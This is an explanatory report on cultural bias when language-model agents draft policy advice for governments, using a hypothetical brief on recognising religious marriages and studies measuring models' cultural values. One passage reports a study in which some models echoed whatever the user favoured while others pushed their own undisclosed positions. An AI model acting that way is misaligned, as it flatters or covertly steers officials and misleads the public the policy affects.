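# Language-model agents as advisers on culturally sensitive public policy: risks and safeguards

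## How language models came to advise governments, and which policies are culturally sensitive

A language model learns patterns from large amounts of text and generates text in response to a prompt. Governments now use these models to prepare policy advice, meaning the evidence summaries, options, recommendations and drafts that shape policy decisions. This raises more cultural questions for policies on marriage, religion, language or the status of a minority than for policies on bridge maintenance, because advice on those subjects depends on values as well as facts, and a model's output can favour one culture's values even when every statement in it is true.

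*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a test of six models on Romanian legislative data, starts from the fact that legislators have little time and rely on staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks to filter and frame information for them. Commercial language models now play this role too. Their leanings are harder to identify than a lobbyist's, and to see why, one has to know roughly how they generate text.

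### Where a cultural tilt comes from

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers how these models produce text. The software splits the input into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into numbers. From these it calculates a probability for every token that might come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce two different answers. The probabilities derive from the training text, so the output tends to repeat what is common in that text and largely omits what is absent from it.

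Developers usually train a model in three stages. They first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, then on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. Bias can enter at any stage, but the first and last deserve a closer look.

A small number of languages and countries supply most of the training data behind many commercial models, as Fourie and colleagues note. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists weaker performance in less common languages among the current limitations. Weaker performance tends to be noticeable, but training data may also have a subtler effect. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, the lawyer Ascher (2026) points out that how people have written about a policy problem in the past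 may shape what a model produces about it now. If most English-language writing on religious marriage treats it as a question of women's legal protection, a model's answer will tend to begin there, even for a ministry whose dispute is about equal treatment of faiths.

Preference tuning can then narrow the range further. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and they adjust the language model to score well on it. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which bases marriage on the consent of two individuals, and 20 prefer answer B, which considers the agreement of two families important. A single reward model reduces this disagreement between two groups to one gap in score between the answers, the logarithm of 80/20. Under the standard formula, a model that produced A and B equally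 often before tuning will produce A 80% of the time if the reward has a weight of one. If the weight is two, it will produce A 94% of the time and B only 6%, although 20% of raters prefer B.

That arithmetic depends on the raters resembling the public in question, and often they do not. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, observe that most research of this kind has aimed at one unified preference among annotators from certain regions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes an amplified bias in Qwen, a Chinese model, to its preference tuning, which is a plausible interpretation of a pattern in the results. The paper also provides evidence against the simple view that a model favours the culture of the country that built it.

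Cultural bias, as it matters for government, is a systematic tilt in a model's output towards the values, assumptions or knowledge of some cultures over those of the people the policy concerns. An occasional skewed answer produced by chance does not count. Bias is relative to a population, so an answer that suits Sweden may be badly tilted for Indonesia. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren and Cook, 2026) also treats bias this way, as a mismatch with the values of a target population.

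### From private habit to ordinary practice

Officials began using generative AI before their employers adopted it. In 2023, 22% of the UK public workers surveyed by Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues used it, and by March 2025 the figure was 55% (*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, 2026). In their European Union sample, 65% used it, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in interviews and case studies, with employees using commercial tools to draft, summarise and analyse, often outside official channels.

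Governments meanwhile became more open to the idea. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, quotes official guidance from January 2024 that generative AI had "the greatest level of immediate application in government". Departments bought licences or built their own tools, then trained their staff. Between October 2025 and February 2026, more than 221,000 British civil servants took part in a learning programme that covered drafting advice, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

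Most public servants now use AI, at least where researchers have asked. *The Alternative People Survey 2026* (Re:State, 2026), which drew 1,747 responses from British civil servants, put AI use at 82%, up from 30% a year earlier. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) bases that figure on a Google-sponsored survey in ten countries, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Neither survey's figure separates policy advice from other uses. The closest evidence on tasks comes from *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026), which reports a 2025 survey of 2,067 members of a British union for public-service managers and professionals. Of those who had encountered AI at work, 75% cited document and information processing and 55% cited writing and communication, which are the main tasks in preparing advice. Nobody has counted how many ministerial briefs are prepared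 with help from a model.

### One brief, from search to draft

Many of these uses are single exchanges, with a question, an answer and perhaps a second question. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that someone has set to pursue a task over many steps, for instance by searching, reading, calling tools and drafting, with little direction between steps. Davis, Jones-Garcia and colleagues (2026), writing about agricultural policy, stress that such systems are flexible and can work across many online tools and sources of data. An official who uses an agent can readily see the instruction and the finished document, but not most of what happened in between.

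Fourie and colleagues divide policymaking into four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting the policy. They assume that none of these functions is neutral.

In a hypothetical country, the law recognises only civil marriages, but some couples marry in a mosque, a temple or a family ceremony and never register. When such a couple separates, the poorer spouse, often the wife, may have no claim on the home or the pension. The justice minister wants to know whether the state should recognise these marriages, so an official instructs an agent to research the question and draft a four-page brief with options and a recommendation. Each step below involves choices, which here means only that the output could have been different, whether or not anything in the software intended it.

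The agent collects material through search queries, and the wording of a query affects what it finds. An English query about "unregistered religious marriage" will favour law commission reports, court judgments and academic articles, many of them from English-speaking countries. A query in Urdu or Arabic would return different sources. Some relevant material, such as the rulings of a local religious council or the case notes of a women's refuge, is hardly available online. Although the agent can go through more text than a team of officials could read, it may still miss evidence about the people whose marriages are at issue.

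The agent must then use the documents it has retrieved to identify the affected groups. If most of them discuss Muslim couples, the analysis may mention Hindu, Sikh and Roma couples only as "other communities". Muslims also disagree among themselves. Some women want recognition because it would give them financial claims; some couples avoid registration on purpose; some scholars oppose any state involvement in the ceremony; some feminists want property rights without giving religious rules legal standing. An analysis that treats the view of the largest representative body as the view of "the community" takes a side in this disagreement, probably without anyone in the ministry noticing. The framing matters as much, because it determines which evidence is relevant. A brief on women's protection would look at divorce and poverty, whereas a brief on religious freedom would look at how the law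 treats the ceremonies of different faiths.

The model then synthesises this material into options. The state could require a civil ceremony before any religious one, as France does. It could license religious celebrants to conduct legally binding weddings, or give separating couples property claims whether or not they married. It could also recognise existing religious marriages retrospectively. A short brief has room for perhaps three of these, and any option left out will not be considered. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) lists the ways a chatbot's answer can steer a reader: what it shows, what it leaves out, what it presents as high quality or as consensus, and what it dismisses. For example, a claim that "experts broadly agree" may reflect only that six of the eight articles came from one legal tradition.

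The model then writes the draft, which puts one option first and settles the terms used. It may describe the couples as having "unregistered marriages" or "informal unions", and the two terms suggest different policies. It may give an objection from religious scholars a paragraph of argument, or reduce it to a remark that "some leaders have expressed concern". Drafting is perhaps what models currently do best, according to Fourie and colleagues, so these choices reach the minister in confident, well-written prose.

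Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, call such choices "discretionary micro-decisions" and regard them as inherent in using agents to compile evidence. The choices also accumulate, since a group that the search missed will stay out of the draft unless a later step looks for it. Human analysts make the same kinds of choice, and Ascher is right that senior officials have always had to manage fallible subordinates. But a minister's office can ask an analyst whom she telephoned and why she left out the Sikh organisations. To check an agent's choices, the office needs a record of its searches and the material it discarded, and someone with the time to read it.

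### Which policies are culturally sensitive

A culturally sensitive domain is a policy area where reasonable answers depend on values, customs or identities that differ between or within societies. Family law, which includes the marriage brief, is the obvious example. Religious dress is another, because a headscarf in a classroom can be a matter of conscience, of state neutrality or of pressure on girls, and a rule that treats it as only one of these will look partisan to many. In schooling for linguistic minorities, people disagree about whether the home language is a bridge to the majority language or something the school should preserve for its own sake. In end-of-life care, they disagree about whether the patient alone, or the patient with the family, should hear the diagnosis and be able to refuse treatment. In disputes over Indigenous land, one side may see the land as property that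 an owner can sell, while the other sees it as a place to which a people belongs and owes duties.

Many questions in these domains are factual. A model can be right or wrong about how many couples in a country have married without registering, but facts alone cannot settle whether the state should recognise those marriages. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), a commentary on an experiment with policy drafting, favours recommendations that meet a complex set of objectives and stakeholder needs over the search for a single right answer. In culturally sensitive domains, people also disagree about what the objectives should be and who counts as a stakeholder.

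Differences between countries are easier to see than differences within a country, which often matter more. French law requires a civil ceremony before any religious one, while Israeli law leaves marriage within the country to religious authorities. Any competent official would find it strange if a brief applied one country's assumptions to the other. But suppose a tenth of a country's population belongs to the minorities in which most unregistered marriages take place. A model could match national opinion on marriage almost perfectly and still be wrong about that tenth, who are the people the policy is for. Matching the minorities' average opinion would not be enough either, because a wife who wants a share of the house and a scholar who wants the state kept out of marriage may belong to the same congregation.

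### Advice, decisions and safeguards

Much public argument about AI in government concerns the automated handling of individual cases, which is common. About half of the AI uses that the US Social Security Administration reported for 2025 supported service delivery and benefits processing, according to Brookings, an American research institute. The well-known failures also involved individual cases. Dutch authorities wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits, and a system in Michigan wrongly accused unemployment claimants of fraud. People who receive a decision on their case can appeal, and a court can compare the decision with the law. Policy advice is addressed only to the government, so the couples in the marriage brief may never learn that an option disappeared at the third step, and they cannot appeal against a summary. Studies of the Dutch and Michigan failures are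 still relevant to policy advice because, as Rystrøm and colleagues read them, they often criticise an excessive focus on the moment of decision at the expense of the steps before and after it, and advice belongs almost wholly to the steps before.

An official who reads the brief may not correct its faults because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Marsh, drawing on work by Medaglia, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept a finding and sideline contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice a problem or look for alternatives because they assume the system must be right. Errors of omission are the greater worry in the marriage brief, since it is easier for a reader to check what the brief says than to notice what it leaves out.

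Governments and researchers mainly propose three safeguards. Human review requires a person to check a model's output, and change or reject it if necessary, before anyone uses it. Transparency means disclosing where and how a model contributed, both to colleagues who rely on the advice and to the public the policy affects. Domain-specific testing means trying a model on the tasks, language, law and population of the administration that will use it. For the justice ministry, this would mean testing it on marriage briefs about the country's minorities, with members of those minorities helping to judge the results.

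## Why a culturally biased adviser is a problem for government

Ministers have always taken advice from people with their own religion, class and opinions, and have mostly managed. It is fair to ask what changes when a language model, rather than an analyst, writes a brief on religious marriage that favours one idea of the family. Critics' four main answers concern who authorised the choices in the advice, whether a minister can judge its source, how many offices share that source, and whom it overlooks. These arguments can be assessed separately, and some are stronger than others.

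### Choices that nobody authorised

The legitimacy argument begins with the position of officials in a democracy:

1. Officials have no mandate of their own, so their power is legitimate only if they carry out impartially what elected representatives have decided.
2. An agent that prepares a brief makes many small choices about what to include and how to present it, and no elected representative has authorised them.
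3. On a culturally sensitive question, such choices favour some people's values over others'.
4. So some power over policy passes to a system that answers to nobody.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) draw on the sociologist Max Weber to argue that responsibility should rest entirely with people. Weber's ideal civil servant executes an order as though he agreed with it. He sets aside his own convictions at work, and in return he carries little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Governments can enforce this bargain because officials want promotion and fear punishment. A model has no comparable stake in anything, and its developer can alter or delete whatever makes it respond to a penalty.

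As it stands, though, the argument also counts against human officials. No parliament authorised a junior analyst to telephone one religious council and not another. Legislation cannot specify choices at that level, and Schmitz and Bryson think a civil service is better for having people who make them differently. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who credits the stability of public administration partly to the variety of moral dispositions among its staff. If one official worries about the wife who has no claim on the pension and another worries about the congregation's freedom, a brief they both review will probably mention both concerns. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares AI systems in public administration to indifferent bureaucrats and warns that they can make the moral dispositions within an agency too similar. Schmitz and Bryson suspect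 that even calling these systems indifferent is optimistic, since a system may favour its provider's interests.

The missing authorisation therefore matters less than it first seems. A minister can authorise her officials to use an agent, much as she authorises them to commission research, but she needs someone who can notice a bad choice and reverse it. Schmitz and Bryson believe that this is feasible, because officials can check what goes into a system and what comes out without understanding its workings. Their example is a system that highlights the disputed points in two documents. A person can read both and see whether it found them. The marriage brief is harder to check because no document contains the correct list of affected groups, so an official would have to repeat much of the research. Schmitz and Bryson also repeat a warning about "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame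 for a system they could not control. An official who signs off a brief with forty sources after ten minutes' reading is in a similar position. The legitimacy argument therefore applies mainly where no accountable person can notice and reverse the agent's bad choices.

### An adviser whose record the minister cannot check

A minister who appoints an adviser can ask where he worked before, which causes he has supported and whether his last advice was good. Economists study such relationships as principal-agent problems, in which a principal gives a task to an agent whose interests may differ from hers. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts for someone else, whether or not software is involved.) The principal cannot fully assess the candidates before she chooses one (adverse selection) or fully observe whether the agent works faithfully afterwards (moral hazard). References, monitoring and the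 threat of dismissal all help to reduce these problems.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* applies this account to politicians and models. In this account, delegation is safe only if the principal can judge the agent's leanings or correct them through incentives. A politician cannot inspect a commercial model's training data or the preferences its developer rewarded, and the model's leanings can change from one version to the next. Incentives do not help either, because a model has no reputation to protect, and its provider, which does, may never learn that a brief on marriage in a distant country was one-sided. A politician therefore knows less about a model's leanings than about a human adviser's, and has less control over them.

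A model's leanings can be hard to see in its advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy. They first made each model choose a side six times per question and treated its usual choice as its position. They then asked for help with each question twice, as a user leaning one way and as a user leaning the other. Two further models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's position. Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user shares that position and +1 when the user opposes it. The average, 2, measures the influence of the model's position, and half the difference, 1, measures the influence of the user's.

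The models behaved very differently on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly argued for whatever the user already favoured, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own position harder. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A minister who saw only the replies without a verdict might mistake the two models for equally impartial. Across all subjects, when replies to hypothetical questions criticised the user's view, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

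These results also support the opposing argument, because they show that a model's behaviour can be tested even if its training is closed to inspection. A permanent secretary asked the same question six times would remember the earlier answers, and few ministers could establish a human adviser's leanings across 220 questions. A minister who knows which way a model leans can allow for it, as she does when she reads a paper from a think tank whose politics she knows. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* adds that officials also make mistakes and show bias, so checking a model's draft is like checking a colleague's. It also warns that if an official does not ask whether a draft has put some political principles above others, the minister may receive a recommendation that rests on assumptions she rejects.

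Correcting for an adviser's bias also requires that someone has measured it on relevant questions and that it remains stable. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* observes that the market offers no specific signals of quality for legislative advice, and that prices and general test scores can be misleading. The delegation argument is therefore a fair description of present conditions, though better testing could change them.

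### Cascading bounded rationality

The people and systems that check advice have limits of their own. Herbert Simon called human decision-making boundedly rational because people lack the time and capacity to weigh everything, so they settle for an option that is good enough. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* extends this idea to "cascading bounded rationality", in which the legislator is short of time, the model is limited by what its training text covers, and the person or second model that checks the work may know little about the subject. An error at one stage is then more likely to survive the next.

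Human reviewers may catch far fewer of a model's omissions if they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model omits an important objection from 20% of its briefs. If a reviewer catches 70% of the omissions and the minister's office catches half of the rest, only 3% of briefs go out without the objection. Those rates assume that the reviewer and the office know things that were missing from the model's training text. If the model, the reviewer and the office all learned about religious marriage from the same English-language reports, the reviewer might catch 20% of the omissions and the office 10% of the rest. The objection would then be missing from 14.4% of briefs, and the two checks would have corrected little more than a quarter of the omissions.

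The paper concludes that the main danger for legislators is the models' ignorance of context, not a stable ideology, which seems to count against calling them biased. It bases this on a test on Romanian laws, in which the models did worst on politically unusual proposals, such as one to earmark funds for a particular religious institution. On familiar subjects, a model can help a legislator by assembling reasons that she would have taken days to find. Whether the problem is ignorance or ideology matters when choosing a remedy, but ignorance can still amount to cultural bias if the gaps repeatedly concern the same people's institutions, because the advice then tilts against those people whatever its ideology.

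### One tilt in many offices

Convergence occurs when many users receive similar framings from the same models, which can look like independent agreement. The concern depends on three assumptions: many offices use the same few models, those models frame a question similarly whoever asks, and officials treat agreement between offices as evidence. If all three hold, a bias too small to matter in one brief can shape policy in a dozen countries, and each country's policy will seem to confirm the others.

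Suppose each of ten justice ministries has a 30% chance of receiving a brief that omits retrospective recognition of religious marriages. On average, three ministries will miss the option, whether they share one adviser or use ten independent ones. With independent advisers, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. With a shared model that omits the option from either every brief or none, the chance is 30%. Officials with independent advisers would learn of the option by comparing briefs, but officials who shared the faulty model would not, because all their briefs would omit it.

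Governments could reduce the risk by using different models. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), several have already bought or built national models, and France and Germany work with the European firms Mistral AI and SAP. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

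Models that give the same wrong answer in a quiz may not share a view of marriage, and the evidence on open-ended questions is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per question from each of 25 models and reported that different models converge on the same core ideas. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time, the answers supposedly formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 750 new answers from 15 models to a nearly identical request. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, followed by many less common images.

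They also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, the pair passed the study's main similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time. Some convergence remained after this correction, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompting reliably produced more variety. If policy framings behave at all like metaphors, most officials who accept a first answer will receive the same framing, and officials who ask for alternatives will often get them.

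How much an official leaves to the model probably also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of data-science contests, found that AI could standardise technical conventions while contestants' strategies remained varied. The study predicts more uniformity where users leave the method unspecified. A ministry that asks the model to compare four named options keeps more of its own thinking than one that asks the model what to do.

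*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the main reply to worries of this kind, mostly with examples from hiring. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety. Human judges also make the same mistakes as each other, partly because they share a culture. Hiring managers, for example, tend to underrate people who speak with a non-native accent. A shared system may also make discrimination easier to detect and remove, since the outcomes depend on a single ranking.

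Only some of this applies to policy. Civil servants who attended the same few universities surely share blind spots, and one developer can correct a fault in a shared model for everybody. But while the number of vacancies determines how many people go without jobs, nothing similar determines how many groups policy overlooks, so every country can overlook the same group. Hedden and Raghavan also rely on competition, because a firm profits from spotting good candidates its rivals missed, but ministries have less to gain from spotting a missed option. The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling applies here with some force. A system that always picks what looks best on present evidence never gathers evidence about the alternatives. If no country tries a form of marriage recognition, the next model will have no evaluation of it to learn from.

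### People who drop out of the options

The exclusion argument applies as much to a single brief as to many. A model's output reflects its training text, so a brief may offer no option that meets the needs of groups that wrote little of that text or appear in it mainly through outsiders' descriptions. Policies will therefore tend to give these groups' interests too little weight, even when the policies are meant for them.

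*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) points out that next-word prediction already puts culturally specific voices at a disadvantage, and filtering makes this worse. Developers use automatic filters to remove harmful material from training text and add guardrails to the finished model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested such systems from organisations on three continents and found that all of them flagged too much text about marginalised groups, particularly text that mentioned transgender people, women or Central America. Human evaluators would have kept most of what the systems removed.

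A text can also mention a group but lose its concepts. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, calls this "concept collapse". The Arabic term *shura*, or consultation, implies a religious and communal authority that "deliberation" lacks in Western democratic theory. Wolof speakers in Senegal use *demokaraasi* more to mean collective security and solidarity than a choice between candidates. An agent that replaced either word with its nearest English equivalent could misstate what people were asking for, even if the brief contained no false sentences.

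The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two kinds of injustice that fit these cases, and *Equity Bias* (2026) applies them to AI. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners discount what people say because of who they are. In the marriage brief, a wife's account of her separation may count as an anecdote beside a court judgment. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when the shared vocabulary has no good way to express someone's experience. The word "unregistered" describes the wife's ceremony by its lack of registration, although her family regards it as complete.

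Officials could supply the missing testimony themselves, for instance by giving the model every response to a consultation, but the model may still underrepresent rare opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 opinions to summarise on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest, even though it had all of them in its input. The minorities were Americans who said that they held a minority view on tariffs or on how AI was changing life, so the test concerned rare opinions and not ethnic groups.

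Models can also help counter exclusion. *The Empty Chair* (2025) used GPT-4o to find perspectives missing from a discussion among undergraduates about their university's sustainability policies. The prompt asked for three people with a possible stake who were not undergraduates, each with a name, description, age, gender and income. A justice ministry could do the same with its marriage brief, and might well be reminded of the Roma couples whom a hurried official forgot. Because this method also depends on training text, it will help most with groups that are well documented but easily forgotten, and least with those about whom hardly anyone has written. In either case, the ministry would still have to speak to the people concerned.

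### Whose culture should the model match?

Cultural bias has to be measured against a baseline, and researchers often use national opinion. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) had two GPT-4 models answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as a citizen of a given country would. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average, so where the average was 4, both 2 and 6 were errors. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the least online text than for those with the most.

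This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can report what people think, but it may not show whether the model gives good advice. For instance, the survey asks whether children suffer when a mother works for pay. In a country where most people agree, a model that firmly disagrees would be marked wrong, though a minister responsible for childcare might want to hear the disagreement. The survey answers used to score the model also depend on how the question is worded. A translator told Kazemi and colleagues that the Vietnamese version asked about mothers who spend too much time working.

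Advice that reflects popular opinion can seriously harm a minority. In November 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on new minarets, although the federal government and parliament had recommended that they reject it. The country had four minarets at the time. The ban took from Muslims, about a twentieth of the population, a freedom that Christians kept. If the government had consulted a model that closely matched majority opinion, the model would have presented the ban as a reasonable answer to public concern, and a test of cultural alignment would have scored that advice as a success.

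Defenders of the majority's standard are right that the decision belongs to the voters and that a foreign company's model has no business resisting it. But advice comes before the decision, and a minister who hears only what most people already think learns no more than an opinion poll would show. The minority's own values may be a better standard, since its members bear the consequences. Minorities disagree among themselves, though, as the marriage brief shows, so someone must still decide whose account of those values counts.

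Human-rights norms protect both the congregation and the dissenter within it. Most states have accepted them by treaty, so they are hard to dismiss as a foreign preference, although some critics consider the usual reading of them Western. But they leave many questions open. In the marriage brief, religious freedom and equality between spouses can support different options. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights declared Muslim applicants' complaints about the minaret ban inadmissible because the ban had not directly affected them, so it did not rule on whether the ban violated their rights.

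Asking for a neutral model does not avoid the choice, because people mean different things by "neutral". A rule can be neutral in its wording but not in its effects. For example, a ten-metre limit on new religious towers does not mention any faith, but it leaves existing steeples standing. An adviser might be neutral by giving no verdict, by giving each side equal space or by serving whatever aims the user has. The models that Pradhan and colleagues tested differed in this way, and the researchers decline to say which behaviour is best. Each of these approaches has faults. Giving equal space makes a side with poor evidence look stronger than it is, and an adviser that withholds its verdict may already have steered the reader by choosing which options to present.

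Some critics reject the idea of a neutral standpoint. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) reports the argument that the "view from nowhere" of AI systems demotes non-Western ways of knowing. For example, a model asked how fatherhood shapes children might answer from developmental psychology, which will sound neutral mainly to readers who share its assumptions. The critics have a point about framing, but that does not mean a ministry should give all factual claims equal weight. Some answers to the question of whether registration reduces poverty among separated wives are better than others.

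Letting the standard depend on the task is more workable. Zaghouani recommends separating factual verification, rhetorical analysis and normative judgement because each has its own standards of evidence and accountability. In the marriage brief, a description of what Hindu or Roma couples want should match what those couples say, including where they disagree. The options should cover every position with serious support among the people affected. The recommendation should follow the minister's stated aims, within the constitution and the country's human-rights obligations. No single culture is then the standard for the whole brief, but someone has to state those aims and answer for them. Some governments have begun to issue orders that define bias in the models they buy. Where a government gives no definition, the developer's preference tuning will in effect determine what counts as bias,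 and Zaghouani warns that such tuning can impose outside norms if its data are not local.

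## Measuring the cultural values that models express, and attempts to correct them

Researchers usually measure a model's cultural leaning by giving it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered and comparing the answers. They can then calculate the gap between the model and a country, and test whether a correction narrows it.

### From ten answers to a distance

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) devised a method of measuring models' cultural values that several later studies follow. They started from the Inglehart-Welzel map, on which political scientists place countries according to answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Eight of these cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality,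 abortion and national pride. The other two are indices of political priorities and of the qualities people want in children.

The map condenses the ten answers into two coordinates. Tao and colleagues took 393,536 responses from 112 countries, collected from 2005 to 2022. They subtracted each question's average from the answers to it and divided by the standard deviation, so that questions with different scales count equally. They then used principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums of the answers that retain the most variation. The horizontal coordinate runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The vertical coordinate runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. Five countries lacked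 valid answers to at least one question, which left 107.

To place a model, the researchers told it to respond as an average human being, asked it the same ten questions and applied the weights from the human survey to its answers. They set the software to choose the most probable token each time instead of drawing one at random, and averaged the results over ten wordings of the instruction. Bias is then the straight-line distance between the model and the country:

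d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

Suppose people's answers on whether abortion is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10, average 4, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 10 gets a standardised score of (10 − 4)/3 = 2. Multiplying all ten standardised answers by their weights and adding the results might give raw coordinates of 1.64 and 0.317. A fixed formula converts these to the scale of the published map: x = 1.81 × 1.64 + 0.38 = 3.35, and y = 1.61 × 0.317 − 0.01 = 0.50. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) uses this point as its reference position, taken from Tao and colleagues' results for GPT models. If an imaginary country lies at (0.35, −0.50), its distance from the model is √(3.00² + 1.00²) = 3.16. If naming the country in the prompt moves the model to (1.15, 0.10), the distance falls to √(0.80² + 0.60²) = 1.00.

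The final version of Tao and colleagues' study covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. All five models' answers fell on the self-expression side of the map, near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were a distance of 0.20 from Finland's on the map and 4.10 from Jordan's.

Later tests found the same lean toward self-expression values. Eren and Cook repeated the method on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found it in all five. Nguyen and Ahmad found it in all ten models they could place, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models.

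Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a different survey, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in ten situations. They asked GPT-5 and three models released in early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate the ratings. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these answers were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings. When compared with the survey ratings for all 90 societies, they matched the United States between 4th and 24th best, depending on the model.

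### Cultural prompting

Cultural prompting means instructing a model to answer from the standpoint of a named country or group. Any official can do it at no cost. Naming a country makes the model more likely to produce words that its training text associates with that country. Some evidence suggests that models contain useful information of this kind. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent 43 countries internally with how similarly people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. It reports correlations between 0.28 and 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone.

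In Tao and colleagues' test, telling GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in a given country reduced the mean distance between the values it expressed and those of the country from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For 29% of countries, though, the distance stayed the same or grew. Some of the largest increases were for countries whose values the default answers had closely matched, such as Finland (from 0.20 to 2.43) and Switzerland (from 0.45 to 2.48).

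Eren and Cook tried a plainer prompt, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name, and then used software to search for a better one. One model proposes instructions, the software tries them on the model under test and measures the mean distance over a set of countries, and the search continues from the instructions that did best. To check that the result carried over to other countries, they tuned the instruction on four fifths of the countries and measured it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every country had been tested. The table gives mean distances for the more successful of their two search methods, with a large model proposing the instructions.

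| Model | No country named | Plain country prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

On average, the plain prompt helped every model. Optimisation cut Llama 4's distance from the countries by 71% but did worse than the plain prompt for Llama 3.3. When a small model proposed the instructions, both search methods left Gemma 3 further from the countries than the plain prompt had. The gains also varied by country. Optimisation moved GPT-OSS 120B 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States, which it was already nearer to.

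The software had tuned the optimised prompt on the same ten questions used in these tests, so only the countries were new. The result therefore does not show that the prompt would bring a model closer to Jordanian opinion on other questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it would. When the researchers tried to infer overall cultural similarity from a few dimensions, the groupings were close to random.

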